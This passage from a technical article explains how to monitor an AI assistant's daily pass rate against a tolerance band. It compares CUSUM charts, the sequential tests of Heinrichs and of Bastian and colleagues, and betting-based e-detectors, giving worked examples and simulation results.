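The remedy is to treat the worst acceptable mean as the starting point, so that the chart is designed to detect a change from 88%, the band edge, to 86%, the level the monitor must catch. The midpoint is 87%, so k is 3 points when measured from the 90% baseline. If h stays at 10 points, this is the ordinary chart from the table with 88% in place of 90%, and the same formula applies.

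| True mean | Mean time to alarm, k = 1 point | Mean time to alarm, k = 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (baseline) | 938 days | tens of thousands of years |
| 89% | 38 days | about 300 years |
| 88% (band edge) | 10 days | 938 days |
| 87.5% | 7 days | 142 days |
| 87% | 6 days | 38 days |
| 86% (must catch) | 4 days | 10 days |
| 84% | 3 days | 4 days |

The figure of tens of thousands of years is unreliable because it depends on the extreme tail of the normal distribution and on a formula that gives too long a time there. In practice, a false alarm at 90% is much more likely to come from a broken scorer or a bad batch of prompts than from ordinary noise.

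With the invented scores in the first table, the ordinary chart raises its alarm on day 7, when S on the new chart is only 5 points. If the next four scores are 88%, 85%, 86% and 83%, S moves to 4, 6, 7 and then 11, so the new chart raises its alarm on day 11.

Within the band, false alarms are most likely when the mean is at the edge, 88%. Raising any day's score can only lower S or leave it unchanged, so it can't make the alarm come earlier. An assistant with a mean of 89% therefore has a longer ARL than one at 88% with the same noise. The mean can also vary from day to day. As long as it never falls below 88% and the daily noise stays independent with the same standard deviation, the ARL is at least 938 days. The 32% chance of a false alarm within a year is an upper limit, reached only if the mean stays at 88% all year. If it stays at 89%, the chance is about 0.3%.

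This chart, the CUSUM for a change from the band edge, is also exactly optimal when the owner fixes the longest delay they will accept after a fall to 86% and wants the shortest ARL anywhere in the band to be as long as possible. Mei considered problems of this kind, in which a fixed limit separates acceptable values from those that need action, such as the legal limit for antimony in drinking water. Mei also shows that a likelihood-ratio test against the whole range of acceptable means leads to the same chart, because the acceptable mean hardest to tell from 86% is always 88%.

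Other charts raise fewer false alarms well inside the band but more at its edge. Mei's simulations correspond to the assistant with a daily standard deviation of 4 points, roughly what 50 prompts a day would give. Each chart's threshold is set so that it detects a fall to 86% after about 20 days on average. The CUSUM tuned to the band edge has an ARL of 233 days at 88% and 31,641 days at 90%. The CUSUM tuned to the baseline has an ARL of only 125 days at 88% but 118,223 days at 90%. Mei's own procedure, built to perform well across the range, falls in between, with 206 and 83,619 days. The assistant's owner should prefer the CUSUM tuned to the band edge, because 31,641 days is already 87 years and a longer ARL at 90% has no practical benefit.

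A limit on each day's score works much less well with a tolerance band. To reach an ARL of 938 days at 88%, the owner would have to lower the limit to 81.9%, and a drop to 86% would then take 52 days on average to detect, compared with 10 for the CUSUM chart.

Raising h to 14 points keeps the chance of a false alarm in a year to at most 5%, even at the band edge. The delay in detecting a 4-point drop then increases from 10 days to 14.

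*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses a similar design. The score is the gap between groups in the rate of favourable decisions, and the acceptable limit is 0.1. The CUSUM adds up the gap's excess over 0.11, which is the limit plus a slack of 0.01, and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. The slack is essential because it makes the sum tend to fall when a model is exactly at the limit. Whether 0.01 is enough depends on the noise. If the measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.02, the chart matches the assistant's, with 938 observations between false alarms at the limit. If the standard deviation is 0.05, there are only 16. The experiment was a proof of concept with 30 simulated observations per model, so it provides little evidence of how often such a chart would raise false alarms in use.

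### Slow detection just beyond the band

The band slows detection, especially of drops only slightly larger than 2 points. A mean of 87.5% is already unacceptable, but it is still above the 87% reference level, so S continues to drift downwards and it takes 142 days for an unlucky run of scores to trigger the alarm. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in simulations of a drop of 0.6 standard deviations. With h = 4, the mean delay was 26.5 days for k = 0.6 but 184 days for k = 1. Siegmund's formula gives 27 and 179 days.

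These small drops, which the chart detects slowly, can cause more failures in total than larger drops it detects quickly. If the assistant again answers 5,000 questions a day, a drop to 86% causes 100 failures a day beyond the tolerated 2 points, or roughly 1,000 over the 10 days or so before the alarm. A drop to 87.5% causes only 25 a day, but these add up to about 3,550 over 142 days. An owner who cares about the total number of failures should therefore not judge the chart only by how quickly it detects the 4-point drop.

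Moving the reference value closer to the band edge shortens the detection delay for small drops. With k = 2.5 points, the threshold has to rise to 17 points to keep the ARL at the edge above 938 days. The delay at 87.5% falls from 142 days to 93, and at 87% from 38 days to 31. At 86% it grows by less than two days, to 12. The change looks worthwhile unless the 4-point drop is far more dangerous than the smaller ones.

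Running more prompts a day shortens every detection delay. With 800 a day instead of 200, the standard deviation halves to 1 point. For k = 3 points, a threshold of 2.6 points then gives an ARL of about 938 days at the edge of the band. A fall to 86% takes just over 3 days to detect, a fall to 87% takes 14, and a fall to 87.5% still takes 77. The owner runs about 2,600 prompts before detecting the 4-point drop to 86%, compared with 2,100 before, so detecting it a week sooner takes about 500 extra prompts. Running 800 prompts on every ordinary day is the larger burden.

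Very large drops need a different supplement, a limit on any single day's pass rate. Bourazas points out that such a limit is itself a CUSUM with h = 0, best suited to a drop twice as large as the distance from the baseline to the limit. Many practitioners therefore run both charts together. The assistant's owner could add an immediate alarm for any day below 80%. With the true pass rate at the band edge, such a day would occur about once in 86 years, so the alarm would hardly affect the false-alarm rate. If a faulty update cut the true pass rate to 78%, the alarm would have an 84% chance of catching it on the first day, compared with 31% for the CUSUM alone.

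The CUSUM is also slow to catch a fault that is present when monitoring starts, for example because a repair has failed. Lucas and Crosier suggested in 1982 starting S at h/2 instead of zero. If the assistant is already at 86% on the first day, this head start reduces the mean delay from 10.4 days to about 6.4. If the mean is acceptable, S usually drops back to zero within days, so the head start adds few false alarms. In the two-sided chart of *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, it shortened the ARL from 465 to 430 days.

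### Watching both directions

For a refusal rate, or for a pass rate whose unexplained rise would also deserve attention, the owner runs a second CUSUM on the amount by which each score exceeds the baseline. An alarm from either chart counts. Bourazas gives the rule for combining them:

1/ARL = 1/ARL(down) + 1/ARL(up)

With no band, two charts that each have an ARL of 938 days therefore raise a false alarm every 469 days on average when run together. To restore the combined ARL to 938 days, the owner has to raise both thresholds, which slows detection.

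A tolerance band nearly eliminates the extra false alarms from running two charts. Suppose the acceptable range runs from 88% to 92% and the upper chart has its reference level at 93%. Within that range, an assistant with a mean of 88% is the most likely to cause a false alarm on the lower chart, but it is so far below 93% that the upper chart will almost never signal. For any constant mean in the band, at most one chart contributes noticeably to the false-alarm rate, and the ARL stays close to 938 days. The two charts can have different settings, so the owner can allow a rise of 4 points but a fall of only 2.

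### Pass/fail counts

All these figures assume a constant standard deviation of 2 points, but a pass rate gets noisier as its mean moves towards 50%. With 200 independent prompts, the daily standard deviation is 2.1 points at a mean of 90% and 2.3 at 88%, the band edge where the owner calibrates the chart. Bourazas accounts for this by dividing the drift and the threshold by the new standard deviation before applying Siegmund's formula. With k = 3 and h = 10 points, the ARL at the band edge then falls from 938 days to about 300. An owner who measures the noise at the baseline and ignores this increase will get about three times as many false alarms at the edge as expected.

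The chart can instead work directly with the number of failures. Its increments come from the log-likelihood ratio of the binomial distribution, which describes how many of m independent prompts fail if each fails with probability p. For a change from p₀ to p₁, Bourazas gives the reference value

k = −m log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) / log[(p₁/(1 − p₁)) / (p₀/(1 − p₀))]

where k is now the number of failures to subtract each day. With m = 200, p₀ = 0.12 at the band edge and p₁ = 0.14, this gives 25.96 failures, almost exactly the 26 that correspond to a pass rate of 87%. The reference value therefore hardly changes, but the threshold has to rise from 20 failures (10 points) to about 27. The ARL at the edge is then back to roughly 938 days, and the delay for a drop to 86% is about 13 days instead of 10. The owner should check the threshold by simulation, because failure counts are somewhat skewed.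 Whole-number counts also mean that only certain values of the ARL are achievable.

The chart could also raise an alarm partway through a day's prompts. Ross and colleagues point to versions of the CUSUM that update after each pass or fail. For the assistant, each failure would add 0.87 to the sum and each pass would subtract 0.13, with a reset at zero as before. This would make little difference for a drop that takes 10 days to detect, but it could detect a sudden collapse most of a day sooner.

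## Tests built for relevant change

The CUSUM chart tuned to the band edge keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if the owner knows the baseline and the daily noise and the scores are independent. Two newer tests estimate the baseline and the noise from the scores and allow for autocorrelation. Their null hypothesis is that the true mean stays within Δ of the baseline throughout, and both bound the lifetime false-alarm probability, usually at 5%. The test by Heinrichs (2023) suits a mean that drifts smoothly, and the test by Bastian and colleagues (2025) suits one that jumps between constant levels.

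### Fitting a smooth curve to the scores

Heinrichs treats each score as a point on a smooth quality curve plus noise. To estimate the curve on a given day, the monitor fits a straight line to the scores around that day, giving the nearest days the most weight and ignoring days beyond a chosen bandwidth. The height of the line on that day is the local linear estimate.

If the true curve bends, a straight-line fit has a small error roughly proportional to the square of the bandwidth. Heinrichs therefore fits a second line with the bandwidth divided by √2, which halves this error. Doubling the second estimate and subtracting the first cancels the errors, giving what statisticians call a jackknife estimate.

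The monitor also needs the long-run variance, because autocorrelated scores make the fitted curve wander more than independent ones. Heinrichs divides the baseline scores into blocks of m scores, where m is roughly the cube root of the number of scores. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the sums of the blocks, the estimate is the average, over all neighbouring pairs, of

(Sⱼ − Sⱼ₊₁)² / 2m

The sum of a long block of m observations has a variance of about m times the long-run variance, so the difference between two neighbouring sums has about twice that variance. Slow drift in the mean nearly cancels in the difference, so it hardly affects the result.

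However, short blocks leave out much of the autocorrelation. With 50 baseline days, the block length m is about 4, which gives 12 blocks and 11 neighbouring pairs. In the earlier example of autocorrelated scores, the long-run variance is 12, but the block estimate averages only 6.5. Even for independent scores, an estimate from 11 pairs has a standard error of about half its value.

With these estimates, the monitor raises an alarm if on any day

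|estimated curve − baseline| > Δ + c × standard error

For the weights in Heinrichs's simulations, the standard error is 1.22 times the square root of the long-run variance, divided by the square root of the number of scores in one bandwidth. The multiplier c allows for the many days on which the curve could stray by chance:

c = (q + ℓ²)/ℓ, where ℓ = √(2 log(0.5 × monitoring period / bandwidth))

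Here q is 2.97 for a 5% false-alarm probability. It comes from the Gumbel distribution, which approximately describes the rescaled maximum of a long stretch of smoothed noise. The proof relies on a theorem about completed series that Heinrichs published with Bücher and Dette in *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?* (2020).

Suppose the assistant's owner monitors for a year with a bandwidth of 15 days, and the scores are independent. The standard error is then 0.63 points and c is 3.56, compared with 1.645 for a single one-sided test. The alarm limit is 2.25 points below the band edge, at 85.75%. After a drop to 86%, the curve will settle just above this limit, so the alarm will go off only when a run of scores that are low by chance pulls the curve below it.

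Doubling the bandwidth to 30 days raises the limit to about 86.4%, but the window then covers 60 days, half of them after the day being estimated, so the owner can complete each estimate only 30 days later. The owner can estimate the latest day from past scores alone, but that estimate is noisier, and the standard error in the alarm rule is for a full window. The CUSUM chart with the same 5% limit on false alarms in a year detects the drop in about 14 days. It is faster because it uses the baseline and the noise, so the owner gets this speed only if they really know both.

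The owner must also decide in advance when monitoring will end, because Heinrichs's test gives every day the same weight. Gösmann, Kley and Dette (2020), in *A new approach for open-end sequential change point monitoring*, consider having to make this choice an essential disadvantage of closed-end tests. Here a distant end date lowers the alarm limit only slightly, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the monitoring period. Extending the period from one year to ten lowers the assistant's limit from 85.75% to about 85.4%. A test without an end date would have to give later days less weight, and Heinrichs expects it would lose power in the distant future.

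### How the smooth-curve test performs

Heinrichs simulated 1,000 runs for each combination of quality curve, type of noise and sample size. The baseline was the average of the first 40, 100 or 200 scores, and monitoring lasted four times as long as the baseline period. The scores had a standard deviation of 5 points. The table gives the percentage of runs with a false alarm when the baseline was 40 scores. Both t-tests repeatedly compare the average of 40 consecutive scores with the baseline, the corrected one with a Bonferroni adjustment.

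| True mean | Noise | Δ | Uncorrected t-test | Corrected t-test | Heinrichs, Gumbel limit | Heinrichs, simulated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Independent | 0 | 81% | 15% | 5% | 29% |
| Smooth 20-point fall, then constant | Independent | 20 points | 26% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Abrupt 20-point fall | Independent | 20 points | 48% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Abrupt 20-point fall | Autocorrelated | 20 points | 63% | 25% | 23% | 29% |

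With no tolerance, the uncorrected t-test raised a false alarm in about 80% of runs with constant quality, whatever the sample size. With a tolerance of 2 points and 40 baseline scores, the rate fell to 3%, because the mean was then well inside the band. When the mean was at the edge of the band, the test again raised far too many alarms.

The last column shows a variant that takes its quantile from simulated noise instead of the Gumbel distribution. Heinrichs introduced it because the largest value of smoothed noise approaches the Gumbel distribution slowly, so simulation should be more accurate. With constant quality and no tolerance, however, the variant raised a false alarm in 29% of runs, compared with close to 5% for the Gumbel version. Heinrichs recommends the Gumbel version.

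The theory assumes that quality changes smoothly, but a faulty update can change it overnight. Heinrichs describes the method as robust to such jumps. The simulations support this only for independent scores, where the Gumbel version had false-alarm rates of 6% to 8%. With autocorrelated noise, the rate was about 25% with 40 baseline scores and 10% to 15% with 200.

The block estimate probably explains part of this excess. In the simulations, Heinrichs shortened the blocks when the measured autocorrelation was weak. One type of noise had an autocorrelation of 0.4 at a lag of one score and none beyond. With 40 baseline scores, the rule would usually give blocks of only one or two scores for this noise. The expected estimate is one third or two thirds of the true long-run variance, respectively, so the alarm limit is too close to the band edge.

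Whether the smooth-curve test detects more than the corrected t-test depends on the shape of the decline. When quality fell smoothly by 20 points and stayed down, with a tolerance of 18 points and 100 baseline scores, the t-test raised an alarm in 78% of runs and the Gumbel version of the smooth-curve test in 43%. When quality rose and fell in waves around a slow decline, with a tolerance of 10 points, the t-test raised an alarm in 1% of runs and the Gumbel version in 93%. The t-test averaged over most of a wave, which hid the dips.

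Heinrichs's theorem also has a less obvious condition, which is that if the curve touches the band edge, it must be curved there, so that it turns back. An assistant that falls to 88% and stays there doesn't meet this condition, yet this is the case that most concerns an owner calibrating at the edge. The second row of the table suggests that the method can still work in this case when the scores are independent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

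Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, criticise the method behind the 2020 theorem for this restriction on the curve's shape. They also say that it is too cautious in small samples and that its bandwidth makes it less sensitive to small excesses over Δ. Their own test has no bandwidth and allows jumps. It compares the baseline average with the average over every later interval above a minimum length, and it sets a stricter limit for short intervals because there are more of them. Either a brief, deep drop or a long, shallow one can therefore trigger it. The test examines a completed series, so it suits a yearly audit of the assistant, but rerunning it daily would bring back the problem of repeated testing.

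### Many jumps and an unknown future

Bastian and colleagues assume that the mean is constant for a while, jumps to a new level, and may jump again any number of times. Under the null hypothesis, all levels lie within Δ of the first. The monitor runs without an end date.

After each score, the monitor searches for a new jump by comparing the sum of the latest scores with the sum of equally many scores before them, for every window length that fits. If a weighted difference exceeds a threshold, the monitor records the estimated date of the jump and then searches only the scores after that date. A setting β, between 0 and 0.5, controls how much weight short windows get. The monitor finds jumps sooner when β is higher.

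Finding a jump doesn't trigger an alarm, because the new level may be acceptable. Let N be the number of baseline scores, t the number of scores so far including the baseline, and s the position of the last jump found. The monitor then computes

√N × ((t − s)/t) × (|baseline average − average since s| − Δ)

and raises an alarm when this statistic exceeds a critical value. Averaging only the scores since the last jump keeps the old level out of the estimate. If the search misses a jump, the average mixes two levels, which can delay the alarm.

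The right critical value depends on future scores. Subtracting Δ keeps the statistic down while the mean is well inside the band, but when the mean is exactly at the edge, noise alone can push the statistic over any given limit. The total risk of a false alarm therefore depends on when the mean will be at the edge over the whole future of the stream. For example, an assistant that will reach 88% next year and stay there for months needs a different critical value today from one that will remain at 90%.

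Bastian and colleagues replace the unknown value with an upper bound in two parts. For the past, they simulate noise over the periods in which the estimated mean was near, at or beyond the edge. For the future, they assume such a period could begin at any time and take the largest value simulated noise reaches over all starting times and lengths. The critical value is the 95% quantile of the larger of the two results, scaled by the same block estimate of the long-run variance that Heinrichs uses. The critical value needs recalculating only when the monitor finds a new jump.

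The definition of "near the edge" allows a margin of log N/√N, which doesn't depend on the noise. With N = 50 baseline scores, the margin is 0.55. That is about half a point if the owner records percentages, but more than half the scale if the owner records fractions between 0 and 1. With fractions, every past period counts as near the edge, which can make the test more cautious than necessary.

The factor (t − s)/t allows monitoring to continue forever, but it makes late changes slow to detect. The critical value is always at least 1.96 times the square root of the long-run variance, or 3.92 points for the assistant with independent scores. Suppose the baseline is 50 days and the mean falls to 86% after 50 days of monitoring. Even if the monitor estimates the date of the fall correctly and the scores after it average exactly 86%, the alarm comes at least 39 days after the fall. If the same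 fall comes after a year of monitoring, the delay is at least 160 days. A 200-day baseline would reduce that minimum to 91 days.

### False alarms and power with several jumps

Bastian and colleagues tested their method on simulated streams with baselines of 50, 100 or 200 scores. Each stream was 20 times as long as its baseline and contained two to six jumps. The tolerance was twice the standard deviation of the noise, whereas the assistant's tolerance is one standard deviation. The table shows how often the test raised an alarm with β = 0.45, the most responsive of the three settings they tried, and each figure is based on 600 streams. The autocorrelated noise in the table has an autocorrelation of 0.4 at a lag of one score and none at longer lags.

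| Largest deviation from the baseline | Independent, N = 50 | Independent, N = 200 | Autocorrelated, N = 50 | Autocorrelated, N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the band | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| At the band edge | 2% | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.2 to 2 standard deviations beyond | 72% | 88% | 70% | 87% |
| 1 to 3 standard deviations beyond | 85% | 94% | 81% | 97% |
| 2 to 4 standard deviations beyond | 96% | 97% | 80% | 94% |

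Inside the band there were no false alarms for any type of noise, baseline length or β. At the edge, the false alarm rate was at most 5%, except with 50 baseline scores, autocorrelated noise and β = 0.45, where it was 10% for both kinds of autocorrelated noise tested. With 600 streams, this is too far above 5% to be chance. Lowering β to 0.3 reduced the rate to 4%, but in most settings the test then missed more of the changes just beyond the edge. For example, with independent scores and a baseline of 50, detection of these changes fell from 72% to 65%.

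For the assistant, a fall to 86% is one standard deviation beyond the edge, which is within the third row's range. Each stream continued for at least 950 scores after the baseline, so the detection rates of 70% to 88% include alarms that came long after the change, and they don't show how long the delays were. An owner who gets one score a day would need more than two and a half years to collect 950, so the delays calculated above are a better guide to how useful the test would be.

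### The largest deviation detected so far

An owner who can't settle on a single Δ can use a running measure that Bastian and colleagues calculate from the same statistic. After each score, it gives the largest Δ that the test would reject at that moment:

|baseline average − average since s| − critical value × t/(√N × (t − s))

If the result is negative, the measure is zero. In the example of the assistant whose score falls to 86% after 50 days of monitoring, 60 days of scores averaging 86% give a measure of at most 2.5 points. The owner can reject any tolerance up to that figure, including the chosen 2 points, but not 3 points.

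Testing many tolerances at once doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm here, as it normally would, because a mean that is more than 3 points from the baseline is also more than 2 points from it. Rejecting one tolerance therefore means rejecting every smaller one. This requires the same critical value for every Δ, so Bastian and colleagues define "near the edge" by the largest deviation estimated so far. The highest value the measure has reached is then a lower confidence limit for the largest true deviation, with a confidence level that approaches 95% as the baseline grows long. The owner can look at this confidence limit before choosing Δ without invalidating the statistics, although doing so makes it tempting to choose a tolerance large enough to avoid an alarm.

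Bastian and colleagues apply the measure to the blood glucose of a 29-year-old man with type 1 diabetes. A sensor recorded a reading about every five minutes, and 100 readings from a quiet night served as the baseline. Four ordinary change-point tests raised an alarm and stopped within the first 33 to 39 readings of monitoring, while the man's glucose was well within the normal range. One of them, from *A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection* (Dette and Gösmann, 2018), splits the record at every possible point and compares the data before and after. Its null hypothesis is that nothing has changed at all, so rejecting it was probably correct. But the man had only woken up and gone about his day, and the tests had stopped before they could detect anything dangerous.

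The running measure stayed below 1.8 mmol/L throughout the roughly three-day recording. Bastian and colleagues consider 4 mmol/L a medically reasonable tolerance, and with that value their test raised no alarm. This shows that the band prevents needless alarms, but the recording contained no dangerous episode, so it doesn't show that the test would catch one. The man's insulin pump adjusted his glucose automatically. Glucose also rises and falls continuously, so a mean that jumps between constant levels describes it poorly.

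The second example, German opinion polls, includes large changes. The baseline was 62 polls from 2020. For the Christian Democrats, the four ordinary tests stopped after 15 to 24 further polls, months before the party's support fell sharply. The running measure stayed at about 0.75 percentage points until March 2021, when it jumped to 2 and soon reached almost 4.

A fall in the measure isn't evidence of recovery. In March 2022 it dropped from 6 points to 1.5 because the monitor had detected a new jump and had fewer polls to average after it. It later rose again, to about 4. To know whether the assistant has ever left the band, an owner should keep the highest value reached and use the current value only to judge the assistant's present state.

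A model's performance can leave the band even when replacing the model wouldn't help much. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) raise this objection to monitoring a model's loss in *Deciding When to Decide*, and instead apply the tolerance to the gap between the deployed decision and the best one available under current conditions. If the assistant's pass rate falls to 86% because users ask harder questions, and the best replacement would score 87%, the gap is only 1 point.

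Their test uses half of the recent data to find the best alternative and the other half to measure the gap, so that luck in the first half doesn't inflate it. The assistant's owner would have to score other models on the same prompts, which takes more work than watching one pass rate, so it makes more sense to do this after an alarm than every day.

### What a 5% guarantee means with 50 baseline scores

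The stated 5% holds only asymptotically, as in the older tests that estimate a baseline, but the two monitoring tests need different quantities to grow. In Heinrichs's theorem, the number of scores per month grows without limit while the quality curve and the monitoring period stay fixed. Monitoring for longer doesn't bring an owner with one score a day closer to this limit.

In their theory, Bastian and colleagues assume that the baseline grows without limit and that the gaps between jumps grow in proportion to it. A sequence of week-long faults with a 50-day baseline is far from these conditions. Their critical value allows for random error in the baseline average, which the ordinary CUSUM chart ignores, but they treat the estimated long-run variance as exact.

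With 50 baseline scores, the error rate can exceed the simulated 10%. The autocorrelated noise in the table had a long-run variance 1.8 times its ordinary variance, but for the assistant's autocorrelated scores the ratio is 3. The block estimate of their long-run variance from 50 days averages 6.5, while the true value is 12. A limit meant to be 1.96 standard errors away is therefore only 1.44 away, and the chance of crossing it in a single comparison rises from 5% to 15%. A baseline of 200 days allows blocks of about 6 days and raises the average estimate to 8.1, but the error rate is still about 11%.

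## Betting-based monitors with a tolerance

Betting-based monitors keep their stated false-alarm rate with any amount of data and need no estimate of the noise, unlike the tests of Heinrichs and of Bastian and colleagues. But they require scores with known limits, such as pass or fail, and a condition on how likely each failure is given the results so far.

### Wealth, fair bets and Ville's inequality

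Imagine a bettor who starts with $1 and bets, prompt by prompt, that the assistant fails too often. The owner tolerates a pass rate of 88%, so the tolerated failure rate m is 12%. Let X be 1 if the assistant fails the next prompt and 0 if it passes. Before seeing the result, the bettor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/m. The result then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ(X − m)

With a stake of about 0.19, a failure raises the wealth by 16.7% and a pass lowers it by 2.3%. If the assistant fails exactly 12% of the time, the gains and losses cancel on average, so the bet is fair.

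The bettor can't expect to profit from an acceptable assistant. Let p be the probability that the next prompt fails, given all earlier results. The expected factor is 1 + λ(p − m), which is at most 1 whenever p ≤ m, so the expected wealth after the prompt is at most the present wealth.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses this factor for any loss between 0 and 1, so the factor also works for grades once the owner rescales them to that range. The limit on λ keeps the wealth from going negative. Statisticians call this wealth an e-process, meaning a non-negative running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, no matter when monitoring stops.

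Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a false-alarm guarantee. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching $20. No stopping rule makes fair or unfavourable bets profitable on average, so the expected wealth on stopping is at most $1. If the chance of reaching $20 were above 5%, that outcome alone would make the expected wealth exceed $1. An alarm at $20 therefore has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

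The owner can check the wealth after every prompt because the inequality holds over the wealth's entire path. Some popular drift detectors lack this guarantee. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that ADWIN, for example, limits the false-alarm probability only within a single window of data, and the number of windows keeps growing.

The actual false-alarm rate is usually a little below α because the wealth jumps past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it. In a simulation from *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026), with a threshold of 20 and an α of 5%, the wealth averaged 27.7 at a false alarm, and 3.7% of the streams raised a false alarm.

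### Choosing the stake

Any stake that depends only on past results keeps the guarantee, but the choice of stake determines how fast the wealth grows after a real drop. If the failure rate rises to q, the logarithm of the wealth grows fastest on average with λ = (q − m)/(m(1 − m)). For q = 14% this gives 0.02/(0.12 × 0.88) = 0.189, the stake used above. A failure then multiplies the wealth by 0.14/0.12 and a pass by 0.86/0.88. These are the likelihood ratios behind the CUSUM chart for pass/fail counts. At a true failure rate of 14%, the average growth in log wealth per prompt is

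0.14 × log(0.14/0.12) + 0.86 × log(0.86/0.88) = 0.0018

With 200 randomly drawn prompts a day, the log of the bettor's wealth grows by 0.36 a day. A bettor who starts with $1 on the day of the drop therefore needs about 8 days to reach $20 (log(20)/0.36).

An owner who can't guess the size of the drop can calculate the stake from past losses. Timans and colleagues set it to (average − m)/(variance + (average − m)²), using the average and variance of those losses. They bet nothing while the average is at or below m, and they cap the stake at 1/(2m).

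### Restarting the bet

The bettor reaches $20 in 8 days only if the bet starts when the assistant gets worse. At the baseline failure rate of 10%, the bettor with a fixed stake of 0.189 loses about 1.06 units of log wealth a day. If the failure rate rises to 14% after 30 days at baseline, the bettor needs about 96 more days to recover those losses and reach $20. If it rises after a year, the bettor needs almost three more years. Timans and colleagues' delay bound also grows in proportion to the time before the change.

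Their variable stake avoids most of these losses, but an average over the whole history is slow to react. After a year at 10%, it takes another year at 14% before the average exceeds 12%. An average over recent days makes the stake respond sooner. Ville's inequality still applies, since the stake depends only on past results.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve the problem by starting a new bet at every monitoring time. In the assistant's case, the bettor adds a fresh dollar each morning. If L is the product of the day's 200 factors and M is the total wealth, then

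M today = L × (M yesterday + 1)

This total is an e-detector, which guarantees a minimum ARL, the mean time to a false alarm. After n days the bettor has put in n dollars, none of which can be expected to grow while the assistant is acceptable. The expected total on the day of the alarm is therefore at most the expected number of days until the alarm. If the alarm is raised when the total reaches $938, the ARL is at least 938 days. This holds for any failure rate in the band, including one that varies from day to day.

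After a drop to 86%, the dollar added that morning takes about log(938)/0.36, or 19 days, to grow to $938. The dollars added on other days can only make the alarm sound sooner, so the delay no longer grows with each good day before the drop.

The bettor can also keep only the most successful bet:

M today = L × max(M yesterday, 1)

Taking logarithms turns this into Page's CUSUM recursion, so the monitor is the pass/fail chart with a different threshold. A threshold of $938 is about 39 when expressed in failures, while the calibrated chart's threshold is only 27. The calibrated chart detects the drop in 13 days. The monitor takes about 6 days longer, but its guarantee requires neither simulation nor independent scores. Shin and colleagues recommend the total over the single best bet when both use this threshold, because the total never reaches it later.

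The same method can bound the lifetime false-alarm probability if the bettor's stakes over all days total at most $1. For example, the bettor could stake 1/(j(j + 1)) dollars on day j and raise the alarm at $20. A drop after one year then takes about 41 days to detect, and a drop after ten years takes about 54.

Restarted bets can also cover several possible drops. The bettor divides each fresh dollar equally among, say, five different stakes, and the average of the five e-detectors is also an e-detector. Splitting the dollar adds at most log(5)/0.36, or about 4.5 days, to the delay after a drop to 86%, compared with betting it all on the best of the five stakes.

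To show that the method needs no model of the data, Shin and colleagues apply it to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80 points. They treat an average margin of −1 or worse as the old state and look for an improvement to above +1, with false alarms at least 1,000 games apart on average. The alarm comes in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. The timing is plausible, but one series isn't enough to estimate the usual delay.

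### Why the order of the prompts matters

The guarantee requires the chance of failure on each prompt, given all earlier results, to be at most m. This conditional-mean condition allows the failure rate to vary within the band and doesn't require normal or independent scores, but a fixed order of prompts can violate it.

Suppose half of the 200 prompts are hard and fail 20% of the time, while the other half fail 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is 11%, which is within the 12% limit. If the hard prompts always come first, the failure probability is above the limit for each of the first 100 prompts. With a stake of 0.189, the expected wealth rises to 4.5 times its morning value before the easy prompts bring it down. A monitor that checks after every prompt can then raise far more false alarms than its guarantee allows.

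Drawing each prompt at random from a large pool restores the condition, because every draw then has the same 11% chance of failure. An owner who prefers a fixed set can keep the stake constant during the day and check the wealth only after the last prompt. If the prompts pass or fail independently within the day, the expected factor by which the wealth is multiplied that day is the product of 1 + λ(pᵢ − m) over all prompts, where pᵢ is the failure probability of prompt i. This product is at most 1 if the average pᵢ is at most m, and in the example it is 0.67.

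### The band edge and the alarm point

The assistant's owner uses two failure rates, 12% as the acceptable limit and 14% to set the stake. Choi develops this separation for predictions in general. The owner specifies one distribution of outcomes at the tolerated boundary and another at an "actionable design point" beyond it, then multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the second to the first. For pass/fail scores with these rates, this is the same as betting with a stake of 0.189. Choi proves that the false-alarm bound holds over the whole tolerated region for one-parameter exponential families, a broad class of distributions, provided that the true distribution belongs to the chosen family.

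Choi simulated 5,000 streams of 200 normally distributed observations for each size of shift in the mean. The tolerated shift was 0.25, the design point was 0.55, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8, and α was 5%.

| True shift | Streams with an alarm | Median time to alarm, if any |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4% | 17.5 observations |
| 0.25 (band edge) | 3.9% | 32 observations |
| 0.35 | 27.1% | 52 observations |
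| 0.45 | 83.0% | 54 observations |
| 0.55 (design point) | 99.6% | 33 observations |
| 0.70 | 100% | 19 observations |

A shift of 0.35 is unacceptable, but the monitor usually fails to detect it within 200 observations. As on the CUSUM chart, the evidence tends to grow only when the true shift exceeds the midpoint between the two settings, which is 0.40 here.

Here too, moving the design point closer to the edge helps detect smaller drops. If the owner sets the stake for 13% instead of 14%, an e-detector with the same guaranteed ARL of 938 days detects a rise to 13% in about 74 days. With the original stake, the wealth hardly grows at 13%. However, the new stake takes about 25 days to detect a rise to 14%, instead of 19.

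The choice of family matters because a bet designed for one kind of change can raise an alarm on another, as Choi found in further simulations without a tolerance. A bet on a shift in the mean raised an alarm in 14% of streams when the mean was unchanged but the variance had risen by 80%. A bet on a larger variance did so in 19% of streams when the variance was unchanged but extreme values had become more common. In most of these cases, a single extreme observation pushed the wealth past the threshold.

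An owner who bets on daily pass rates as if they were normally distributed runs a similar risk if the noise is larger than assumed. Betting on individual passes and failures avoids this risk because the factor 1 + λ(X − m) is linear in X, so its expected value depends only on the mean of X.

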